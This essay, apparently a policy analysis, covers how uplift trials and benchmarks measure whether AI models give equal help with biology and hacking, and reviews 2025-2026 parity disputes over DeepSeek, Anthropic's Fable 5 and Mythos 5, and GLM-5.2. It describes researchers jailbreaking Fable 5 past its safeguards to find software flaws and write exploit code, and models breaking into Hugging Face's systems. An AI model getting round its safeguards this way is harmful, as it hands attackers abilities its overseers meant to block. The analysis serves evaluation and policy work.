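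Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. The internet group's completion rate was 6.6%. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion to about 12%.

The trial shows even less about whether two models are equal. Participants could switch freely between the three companies' models, so the trial produced only one combined result. If one model had helped people and another had misled them, the group's average could have been the same.

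Separate trials would not solve this problem. Suppose one trial of this size tested Alder and another tested Birch, and neither found a significant uplift. Alder might still double the completion rate while Birch has no effect on it.

### Why novices gained more at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a large uplift on tasks done on a computer. Novices answered biology questions and solved design and coding problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy itself somewhat more than tripled. Novices with AI outperformed experts who had only the internet on three of the four question sets that experts had also answered.

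The groups were small. Ten people answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI, and 47 others did the coding tasks, usually one each. Hundreds of answers from ten people can give a precise estimate for those ten, but they are weaker evidence about novices in general.

Anthropic also found an uplift in written plans when it tested Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhD-level training planned a difficult laboratory procedure, and graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each plan contained. The plans averaged 4.3 failures for the twelve people who used Mythos Preview and 6.6 for the ten who used Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview plans were also significantly better than those of six people who had only the internet. Nobody carried out the plans, and Anthropic stresses that even a perfect plan would be hard to execute.

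The results differ partly because someone answering a written question can copy the model's answer, whereas someone in a laboratory still has to do the work. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

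The participants were hindered by the models' mistakes as well as by their own lack of practical skill. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. An expert might have noticed the errors, but most of the participants had no way to tell.

Help with each step also has a smaller visible effect on whether people complete a long task. If a task has five independent steps and a model raises the chance of success at each from 55% to 65%, the chance of completing the whole task rises from 0.55⁵ ≈ 5% to 0.65⁵ ≈ 12%. A trial with 75 people per group would usually fail to detect this increase.

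Finally, uplift depends on what the comparison group has. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, both groups received a scientific paper containing most of what they needed. The group without AI scored 58% and the group with it scored 53%. That task also had problems with refusals and an incomplete prompt, but the result makes sense because the paper left less for a model to find.

### A trial with three groups

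A claim that two models give equal uplift needs a trial designed to compare them:

1. Assign people at random to model A, model B or neither. All three groups can use the internet.
2. Give everyone the same training, time, equipment and pay.
3. Offer both models through the same interface, without their names.
4. Have judges score the results without knowing who had which model.
5. Fix the main outcome, the margin, the number of people and the analysis before the trial starts.

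Hong and colleagues could not hide from participants whether they had AI. A study comparing two models can hide which model each participant has, so that people don't try harder when given the more famous one. Some may still recognise a model's style, so the organisers should ask everyone at the end to guess which model they had.

Equal training can also be unfair if most participants already use one company's products. The organisers should record each person's experience, and they could train everyone to the same standard with their assigned model. Whether that training is appropriate depends on the claim. Familiarity is part of the uplift for novices starting tomorrow, but it may not matter for novices a year from now.

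Cheating in such a trial tends to make the groups look alike. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, warns that people in the comparison group may see AI text in search results, use public models after hours or get tips from friends in another group. If people with Birch secretly use Alder at home, two unequal models may appear equal. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the trial's devices, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still admitted to using them occasionally.

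The group with neither model isn't needed to calculate the difference between the models. If *A*, *B* and *N* are the three completion rates, the difference between the two uplifts is

(*A* − *N*) − (*B* − *N*) = *A* − *B*,

and *N* drops out. But without *N*, nobody can tell what a tie means:

| Model A | Model B | Neither | What the tie means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 5% | The models helped by about the same amount |
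| 5% | 5% | 5% | There is no sign that either model helped |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | The task was too easy to measure any help |

The middle row could come from two useless models, from two very capable models whose users did not know how to use them, or from a task so hard that help with some steps rarely led to success. The main result of the 2025 laboratory trial resembles this row, except that the trial had one AI group instead of two. A company that tested only A and B under those conditions would have found a tie, and could have presented it as evidence that the models were equally dangerous or equally safe.

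Running each model without a person helps separate these explanations. Five such runs with Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than biologists using the same model. On one set of molecular biology questions, Zhang and colleagues report that models alone scored 49% and novices using them scored 25%. When users do this much worse than the model does alone, a better model may give them no more uplift than a worse one. The two models would then provide equal uplift to those users, but that could change once the users learned to use the better model.

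### How many people

The earlier formula for equivalence tests also gives the size of a trial, with people in place of runs. If 5% of people complete the task with either model and the margin is 5 points, an 80% chance of showing equality takes

*n* = 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 × (2.927/0.05)² ≈ 325 people per group.

Three groups of that size need about 975 people, over six times as many as the 2025 trial. In a post for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), one of that trial's researchers puts its cost at $1.9 million. At the same cost per person, the larger trial would cost about $12 million, though it should be cheaper because most of the costs are fixed.

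Even this trial would prove little. If 5% of people succeed with model A, a model with which nobody succeeds is only 5 points behind, so a 5-point margin covers all the help that A gives. The margin should be no more than about half of the known benefit, as in the reteplase trial described earlier. Halving it to 2.5 points raises the number of people needed to about 1,300 per group.

It is better to choose a task that more people can complete with a model's help, or to give them longer:

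| Completion with either model | Margin | People per model to show equality | People per model to show "no more uplift" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 points | 325 | 235 |
| 5% | 2.5 points | 1,300 | 940 |
| 25% | 10 points | 320 | 230 |
| 25% | 5 points | 1,290 | 930 |

Suppose 25% of participants succeed when given either model, and 5% succeed when given neither. The uplift is 20 percentage points, so a 10-point margin is defensible. The group given neither model can be much smaller than the others, because a few dozen people are enough to confirm an effect that large. The trial then needs about 700 people.

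In the cell-growing task, AI raised success by 13.6 percentage points. If two models both gave that uplift, showing that their effects differ by less than half of it (6.8 points) would require about 800 people per model.

Studies can recruit hundreds of people when participants don't need a laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study of an unreleased model that invited over 7,000 people and ended with 527 usable teams of non-experts. But the study covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with three groups in each domain. An even split would leave about 44 teams per group, enough for a margin of about 27 points at a 25% success rate.

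A graded score gives more information per person than recording only success or failure. If the score has a standard deviation σ and the margin is *m*, the number of people needed per group is *n* = 2σ² × (2.927/*m*)². For example, if the number of critical failures in a plan has a standard deviation of 2 between people and the margin is one failure, about 70 people per group would be enough. Anthropic's comparison of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 used groups of 12 and 10, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned people to them at random.

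A claim of equal uplift should hold both when dropouts are counted as failures and when they are left out. Of the 153 novices, 25 left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures. That is cautious when the aim is to show that AI helps, but it also shrinks the difference between the groups. In the cell-growing task, the gap was 14 points with dropouts included and 17 points among people who stayed. Leaving out dropouts can also mislead, since people may quit because their model isn't helping them.

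### Novices and experts

Two models can be equally useful to novices but not to experts. Suppose Birch often produces excellent plans, but most of them contain a serious mistake, while Alder produces ordinary plans with few mistakes. Novices can't spot Birch's mistakes and succeed 10% of the time with either model. Experts correct the mistakes, and succeed 60% of the time with Birch and 30% with Alder.

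The system card for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, reports that the model performed better on scientific tasks when the user had more expertise. When Anthropic studied Mythos 5.1, the model's successor, it found that users who knew how to challenge the model's advice caught more of its errors, while other users carried the errors forward.

But a model may also make expertise matter less. Anthropic paired biologists with experts in using AI and asked each pair to work out how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. With Mythos 5, two of the three pairs without a plant-disease specialist beat all three pairs that had one. The pairs took 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. With Mythos 5.1, the pairs with a plant-disease specialist did slightly better than those without.

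The exercises do not show that Mythos 5.1 helps generalists less. One had six pairs and the other had five. Neither had a group without AI, so nobody knows how far ahead the specialists would have been without a model. The 72.5 days are the graders' estimate.

Results may differ between novices and experts, so a claim about both needs a full-sized trial of each. Trials with experts are much harder to run. METR's post points out that experts are difficult to recruit and that success is hard to define when the task is new research. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed AI's effect on participants' success at growing cells, but they had admitted only novices, so they could not have seen much of a difference.

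### Uplift in cyberattacks

Human trials of cyberattack uplift have lagged behind those in biology, and the closest studies measure something else. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes a pilot experiment on defence, in which each participant repairs two software flaws with AI and two without, with 30 minutes for each flaw. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025) did not test AI assistance, but it gives an idea of how many skilled attackers a study can expect to recruit. Its three rounds had 19, 20 and 22 participants, who had taken a cybersecurity skills test and spent two days trying to break into a small business network.

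With 20 people per model and a 50% success rate in both groups, the 90% interval for the difference would run from about −24 to +24 percentage points, which is far too wide to support a claim of equality.

Having each participant use every model would help, as in generic drug trials that give each volunteer both products. A participant could attack some targets with Alder, some with Birch and some with neither, in random order. This works for short, separate tasks but would not work for eight weeks of laboratory work, because people would carry what they learned with one model over to the next.

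Cyber trials are also easier to run, because participants can work from home, and software can reset a simulated network in minutes and record how far each person got. A trial with several hundred novices should therefore cost much less on a cyber range than in a laboratory.

Human trials are also less necessary when a model can carry out an attack alone. If a novice can start the model and give it a target, the model's success rate is a reasonable lower bound on the novice's. A human trial then mainly measures how many novices can complete those steps, and how much a skilled person adds by stepping in when the model gets stuck.

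### When the models change first

Four new frontier models came out while the 2025 laboratory trial was running. Hong and colleagues added GPT-5 with about two weeks left and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. They published the results six months after the trial ended. If a trial on the same schedule began with Mythos Preview in April 2026, its results would come out in December, after Anthropic had released Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1.

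Newer models may not have the weaknesses that limited older ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models gave better advice than those of mid-2025, and in some cases recommended the right materials and method where an older model had recommended the wrong ones. The 2025 trial therefore can't put an upper limit on the uplift from current models. Even if two older models were equal, their successors may not be, because they may have improved by different amounts.

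Adding new models halfway through a trial keeps it realistic but makes it unsuitable for comparing particular models. A trial that tests whether two models are equally capable has to use the same two checkpoints throughout, and the claim has to name them.

METR's post proposes running a large trial about every six months and using quicker tests for the releases in between. The trials would show whether the quicker tests can be trusted. The post limits this approach to releases a developer can reverse, so for an open-weight model the trial has to come before release.

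The post also describes a trial that never stops, in which new participants join as new models appear. It would have to keep assigning some people to the reference model and others to no model. People are getting better at using AI and the internet is changing, so a group from December would not be comparable with one from June.

### What cheaper studies can support

A quicker option is to test only part of the full task. In the 2025 trial, growing cells separated the groups better than the complete sequence did. A tie on one such skill supports a claim about that skill only, since two models could be equally good at explaining how to grow cells but differ in the design work that most of the novices failed.

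Having participants write plans for experts to grade is faster still, and these studies can include people who would never get permission to do the laboratory work. If the plans written with one model are clearly better, that is good evidence that the two models don't help equally with planning. A tie doesn't show who could carry out the plans.

Asking experts to rate a model takes only a handful of people, but the ratings are coarse. Anthropic has its experts rate uplift from 0 to 4, and on a scale with five values, a real improvement can easily leave every rating unchanged. Biology experts who had tested both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated Mythos 5.1 equal or lower. Two chemistry experts rated the models equal, and a third gave Mythos 5.1 a zero. Anthropic still concluded from the whole set of evaluations that Mythos 5.1 was modestly more capable.

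These experts also used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without its safeguards, and Anthropic suspects that this version showed some weaknesses more strongly than the released model. The ratings help show how a model goes wrong, but they are too few and too coarse to establish equal uplift.

Automated tests of laboratory judgement do not include human participants. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave models records from 20 real research decisions and asked them to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. If the two results are independent, the 90% interval for the difference is about −9 to +9 points, which is too wide to show that the models are within 5 points of each other. The median time per task was 5 minutes for Astra and 35 minutes for Opus 5.5.

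One-sentence hints showed that the models often had knowledge they had failed to use. An expert could supply such hints, which a novice usually could not, so models that tie without hints may not tie when experts use them. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes a larger benchmark of 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. The benchmark is closer to daily laboratory work than tests that use clean images from scientific papers, but it still measures the model without a user.

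*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes from a trial run with volunteers that uplift studies should aim for a rich description of how AI changes what people do, and that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for them. It argues that regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Description can show why people fail, and the later analysis of conversations from the 2025 trial shows how much it can add. But a developer that wants to skip a safeguard because two models are equal needs a yes-or-no answer, which a description of ten people can't provide.

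A cheap test could replace a full trial if earlier trials had shown that gaps between models on the test predict gaps in what people achieve. Showing this would require running both the test and a trial on several pairs of models. The evidence so far gives little reason to expect that test results will predict trial results. By 2025 the leading models were beating experts on biology benchmarks, but novices who had those models for eight weeks completed the core tasks no more often than novices without them.

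## How parity claims entered the policy disputes of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, American officials, companies and newspapers argued over whether one model had caught up with another. They rarely waited for an eight-week trial, and usually had only a developer's own scores, a short demonstration or a single benchmark run. Some of these comparisons appear in official letters available to the public. In other cases, commentators assumed that a claim would influence the government.

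### DeepSeek R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek reported that R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, R1 scored 79.8% and o1 79.2%. The other tests covered programming, science and general knowledge. None of the tests measured hacking ability or help with biological weapons, so DeepSeek made no claim about dangerous capabilities.

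People still used the result to argue about national security. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and opponents took R1 as proof that these controls had failed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the controls now mattered more, and that DeepSeek's V3, the model underlying R1, was close to American models seven to ten months older. Even if R1 and o1 were exactly equal, benchmark scores could not settle this argument, because judging the controls requires knowing how good DeepSeek's model would have been with unrestricted access to chips.

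The claim's effect on policy is hard to document. President Trump called R1's release a "wake-up call" for American industry, which shows that it had his attention but not that it changed a decision. Restrictions on using DeepSeek's models are easier to trace. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Republican Senator Cotton (2026) noted that the Pentagon already bars its agencies and contractors from using them. He wanted to extend the ban to more Chinese models and keep strict controls on chips. His reasons were that cheap, "good enough" Chinese models were spreading and might contain backdoors. He did not claim that they equalled American models at hacking.

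The US government published its own comparison eight months after DeepSeek released R1. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares R1, an updated R1 and the newer V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, found the largest gap in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and described DeepSeek as "trailing far behind". Tom's Hardware (2025) pointed out that CAISI had not tested DeepSeek's latest release, V3.2.

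These results do not show that DeepSeek was wrong in January. The American models included Claude Opus 4 (released in May 2025) and GPT-5 (released in August 2025), but not o1. R1 could have equalled o1 when DeepSeek released it and still trailed GPT-5 by the autumn.

A later evaluation shows more clearly how a developer's choice of tests can make models look equally capable. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then both about two months old. CAISI, which had committed to its benchmarks in advance and kept some of them private, found that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

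| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics competitions | 96–97% | 96–100% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private) | 44% | 78% |
| Difficult capture-the-flag tasks | 32% (partly estimated) | 71% |

V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 had nearly equal results in mathematics, but on CAISI's combined scale V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points on that scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a 460-point gap multiplies them by about 14. If V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve it about 93% of the time.

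### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic argued against a restriction on its own models by comparing them with other models. It had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners.

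On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

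Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the ability Fable 5 had shown was "widely available from other models", including GPT-5.5.

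Anthropic gave its evidence on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which reports that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit could reproduce it, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

Haiku 4.5's success supports Anthropic's reply, but it also shows that the reply covers little. On ExploitBench, Haiku 4.5 was far behind Mythos Preview even at triggering flaws, so a task that both Haiku 4.5 and a Mythos model can do cannot show how much they differ. In the same post, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws more effectively than any other model. This is consistent with the reply because GPT-5.5 can match the model on everything in Amazon's report and still be far behind it on harder work.

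Officials worried about what else the jailbreak would allow. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the jailbreak unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, also rejected Anthropic's reply, arguing that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor. If the jailbreak did that, it would have given users abilities that GPT-5.5 could not, and a comparison on Amazon's examples would not have shown the danger.

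Anthropic said Amazon's jailbreak had unblocked only routine defensive work. Anthropic's safeguards deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and agreed. She said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the researchers had asked questions that normal defenders would ask.

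A fairly simple test could have shown who was right: using the jailbreak to ask Fable 5 for exploits that Mythos 5 can write and GPT-5.5 cannot. If Fable 5 still refused, the jailbreak gave attackers little that they could not get elsewhere. If it wrote the exploits, the officials' fear was justified. Neither Anthropic nor the officials described such a test.

An administration official also compared models, telling Axios that others were not national security threats because they had not reached Mythos's level. Any model that did, the official said, would have to go through the administration. On the benchmarks described earlier, GPT-5.5 was well behind Mythos Preview at developing exploits, which supports part of this claim. But the official named no test or margin, so a developer could not tell whether its next model would reach that level.

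In a letter on 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked the Commerce Department whether the capability that concerned it was unique to one model or also present in unrestricted models, including open-weight ones (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether the Department had evaluated all models against the same standard. In August, five senators asked the administration for criteria that would treat developers "with comparable capabilities" consistently (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

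Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July. He said that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and that other agencies had not reviewed it (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler said that CAISI was responsible for such assessments. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that he also described the restrictions as a step towards objective standards for the whole government. These exchanges show that the comparison with other models had become a question for Congress, but not that the comparison changed the order.

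The way access returned suggests that the government did not accept Anthropic's argument about GPT-5.5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models four days later, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and had promised the government expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. In his letter of 26 June, quoted in *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Lutnick credited the talks with "significant progress". In the final withdrawal, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to the risks "now presented"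 by the models. Both statements are easier to explain if the government was satisfied with the changes than if it had accepted Anthropic's argument.

The administration may also have been concerned about Chinese access to Mythos, which no comparison with other models could resolve. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported worries that China could copy Mythos by training another model on its outputs. Anthropic said officials had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak. If officials did have this concern, it was about the whole model, so GPT-5.5's ability to find the flaws in Amazon's report would not matter.

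After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

Anthropic's reply of 12 June mainly addressed the first criterion. Amazon's examples would score low on it because so many models can do the same. The second criterion requires testers to try the jailbreak on other tasks, and this was the point on which Anthropic and the government disagreed.

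### GLM-5.2 and the Wall Street Journal

The Chinese company Z.ai began offering GLM-5.2 to its subscribers on 13 June, the day after the order against Anthropic, and published the weights three days later. The timing made the model part of the same dispute. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described an industry confused about how to measure AI risk.

At the end of June the Wall Street Journal ran the headline "China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race". Slashdot's *China's AI Matches Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Causing Worry Over US Restrictions* includes extracts from the article, which was more careful than its headline. The reporters wrote that Chinese systems had matched Mythos "in some cybersecurity scenarios" and that GLM-5.2 still lagged on other tasks. They also cited "researchers" for the claim that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 could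 match Mythos at finding bugs when given further instructions.

The article's named evidence included a benchmark by Semgrep, the code-scanning company. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) did not test Mythos, despite its title. It tested whether models could find one type of flaw, in which a program shows a user someone else's data because it never checks who is asking. Changing the number in a web address might be enough to open another customer's record. The score, called F1, combines the share of a model's reports that are real (precision) with the share of the real flaws that it finds (recall):

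F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Semgrep repeated the benchmark in August and reported the results in *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026). Semgrep's June post gives two different scores for Opus 4.8.

| Model | F1 in June | F1 in August |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 39% | 26.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28% or 32% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | – |
| GPT-5.5 in Semgrep's own harness | 61% | – |
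| GLM-5.3 | – | 23.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 65.6% |

In June GLM-5.2 beat Opus 4.8 by 7 or 11 points, but that was a single run, and the two models used different harnesses. A harness can change a score by far more than 11 points. GPT-5.5 went from 20% to 61% when Semgrep put it in a system that lists the places where the target flaws can occur and points the model to them.

By August, GLM-5.2's score had fallen by 12 points, more than its June lead. Semgrep's percentages are consistent with GLM-5.2 finding 19 of 119 flaws and Opus 4.8 finding 17. If those counts are right and the results are independent, the 90% interval for the difference in recall is about −6 to +9 points.

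Semgrep had warned that its June result came from "one task, one dataset, one run" and did not mean that open-weight models had caught up. Its later *Grounded or Gamed?* reports no sign that the models were gaming the benchmark on the one code repository it rechecked. The result therefore probably didn't come from cheating, but it covered only one kind of flaw.

The argument that GLM-5.2 equals Mythos relies on two comparisons. GLM-5.2 matched or beat Opus 4.8 on Semgrep's benchmark, and researchers said that Opus 4.8 could match Mythos at finding bugs if given further instructions. Even if both statements are true, they describe different tasks, so together they don't show that GLM-5.2 equals Mythos at either task.

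The blogger thezvi made a broader objection in *WSJ Article Claiming China Has Matched Anthropic Is Obvious Nonsense*, while accepting that GLM-5.2 could find most of the flaws that Mythos finds if someone pointed it to the right code. Mythos stood out because it could find flaws by itself, at scale, and chain them into working exploits. AISLE's April tests had already made this distinction familiar, and it is a good reason to reject the headline. The post also put GPT-5.6 Sol far behind Mythos at this kind of work, which now looks less certain because AISI later found Sol and Mythos 5 close on its simulated corporate network.

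### CAISI's assessment in July

Soon afterwards, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview on the same tasks. Its ExploitBench scores include partial credit for progress towards full control of a browser component.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| Difficult capture-the-flag tasks | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

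GLM-5.2 trailed Mythos Preview by 36 points on ExploitBench, with a 90% interval of about 33 to 38 points based on CAISI's standard errors. The gap is too large to count as parity under any reasonable margin. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. It also thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when Z.ai released it. Z.ai had published no cyber scores for GLM-5.2, so the claim that the model had matched Mythos did not come from its developer.

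On the capture-the-flag tasks alone, GPT-5.5 would look level with Mythos Preview or slightly ahead of it, but on ExploitBench it was 16 points behind.

CAISI's figures probably understate what an attacker could do with GLM-5.2, because CAISI used a standard harness and fixed budgets and did not train the model further. Refusals probably don't explain the gap on ExploitBench, since GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks CAISI checked. Britain's AISI also put GLM-5.2 near Opus 4.6 on short tasks and further behind on whole attacks. That agreement eases the suspicion of bias a reader might have because CAISI, unlike AISI, belongs to the department whose secretary had celebrated American dominance.

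Commentators expected the headline to influence policy, but there is much less evidence that it did. The Journal's reporters wrote that the development was "poised" to put pressure on the White House. In Tech Times' *AI Export Controls Fail Their First Real Test* (2026), a commentator argued that GLM-5.2 had matched or approached American models at the kind of work that had justified the ban. But the government had restored some users' access to Mythos 5 before the Journal's article appeared, and Lutnick did not mention any Chinese model in his published reasons.

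A weaker claim about Chinese progress did reach Congress. The senators who wrote in August warned that Chinese models were "rapidly narrowing the performance gap" and that sudden restrictions would push customers towards them. This argument doesn't depend on Chinese models being equally good at hacking, because a company that has just lost access to Fable 5 may switch to a clearly worse Chinese model if it is cheap, reliable and good enough for the work.

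### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai claimed a score of 84.5% for the model on CyberGym, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 ranked third among the models Z.ai tested, behind those two.

The CyberGym result is weak evidence of parity because that benchmark was already close to saturation. The comparison with Fable 5 could also be misleading. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8. If Z.ai tested the public version, some of Fable 5's score may come from Opus 4.8's responses.

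Z.ai's more important claim was that GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench. Doubling that would give about 43%, slightly above GPT-5.5's score and well below Mythos Preview's. This is only a rough comparison, because Z.ai may have used a different setup from CAISI's.

Semgrep independently tested GLM-5.3 on the day of its release. The model scored about the same as Opus 4.8, at about a seventh of the cost per real flaw found, and slightly below GLM-5.2. Semgrep could not yet tell whether that small drop was real. Its benchmark does not test exploit writing, so the result neither confirms nor refutes Z.ai's main claim.

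Z.ai is documented to have held back the weights because of its own capability findings, but the effect on governments is less clear. Axios wrote that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open-weight models as they approached closed ones. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the release lent credibility to both sides of the debate over whether such models are too dangerous to publish.

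### The opposite mistake

Exaggerating the gap between two models can mislead people as badly as falsely claiming that they are equal. CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, which had found more than 500 flaws in open-source software, and anyone could download GLM-5.2 and remove its safeguards. Yet readers who learned that it was nowhere near Mythos might have concluded that it was harmless. Some evidence about its risk does not depend on how it compares with Mythos. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) cited a security consultant who said that people on Russian-language hacking forums were already discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2. The consultant added that many of the AI-written attacks seen so far were not very good.

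Lutnick's remark that DeepSeek was trailing far behind could lead to a similar mistake. It fairly described CAISI's results in September 2025, at least for cyber tasks. Less than ten months later, CAISI found that an open-weight Chinese model was level with an American model released in February 2026. In the same month as that finding, the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated corporate attack, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so.

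A lead of a few months is valuable only if people use the time. CAISI's reports suggest that Chinese models were about eight months behind in general ability in spring 2026, and that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind Opus 4.6 in cyber ability. If an open-weight model took four to eight months to match Mythos Preview, which was announced in April, software makers would have until some time between August and December. They may have longer, since Mythos Preview was well ahead of the earlier trend. A company that heard only that American AI dominates would have little reason to hurry.

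Officials can also use an exaggerated gap to restrict the wrong model, or only one of several that need attention. The official who said in June that other models were not national security threats assumed that danger begins at the level of Mythos. Whether GPT-5.6 Sol was at "Mythos level" depends on the test, but it was dangerous enough that in July it and an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems.

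Restrictions also hinder defenders. The National Security Agency was among the users that lost access to Anthropic's models in June, according to the Journal. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, safeguards kept the company from using the leading American models for the work, so it used GLM-5.2.

Part of the confusion comes from measuring gaps between models in both benchmark points and months. GLM-5.2 came out ten weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and scored 36 points lower on ExploitBench. An official deciding whether GLM-5.2 needs the same restrictions as Mythos Preview should look at the score gap, while a software maker deciding how quickly to fix flaws in its software should ask how soon an open-weight model will close that gap.
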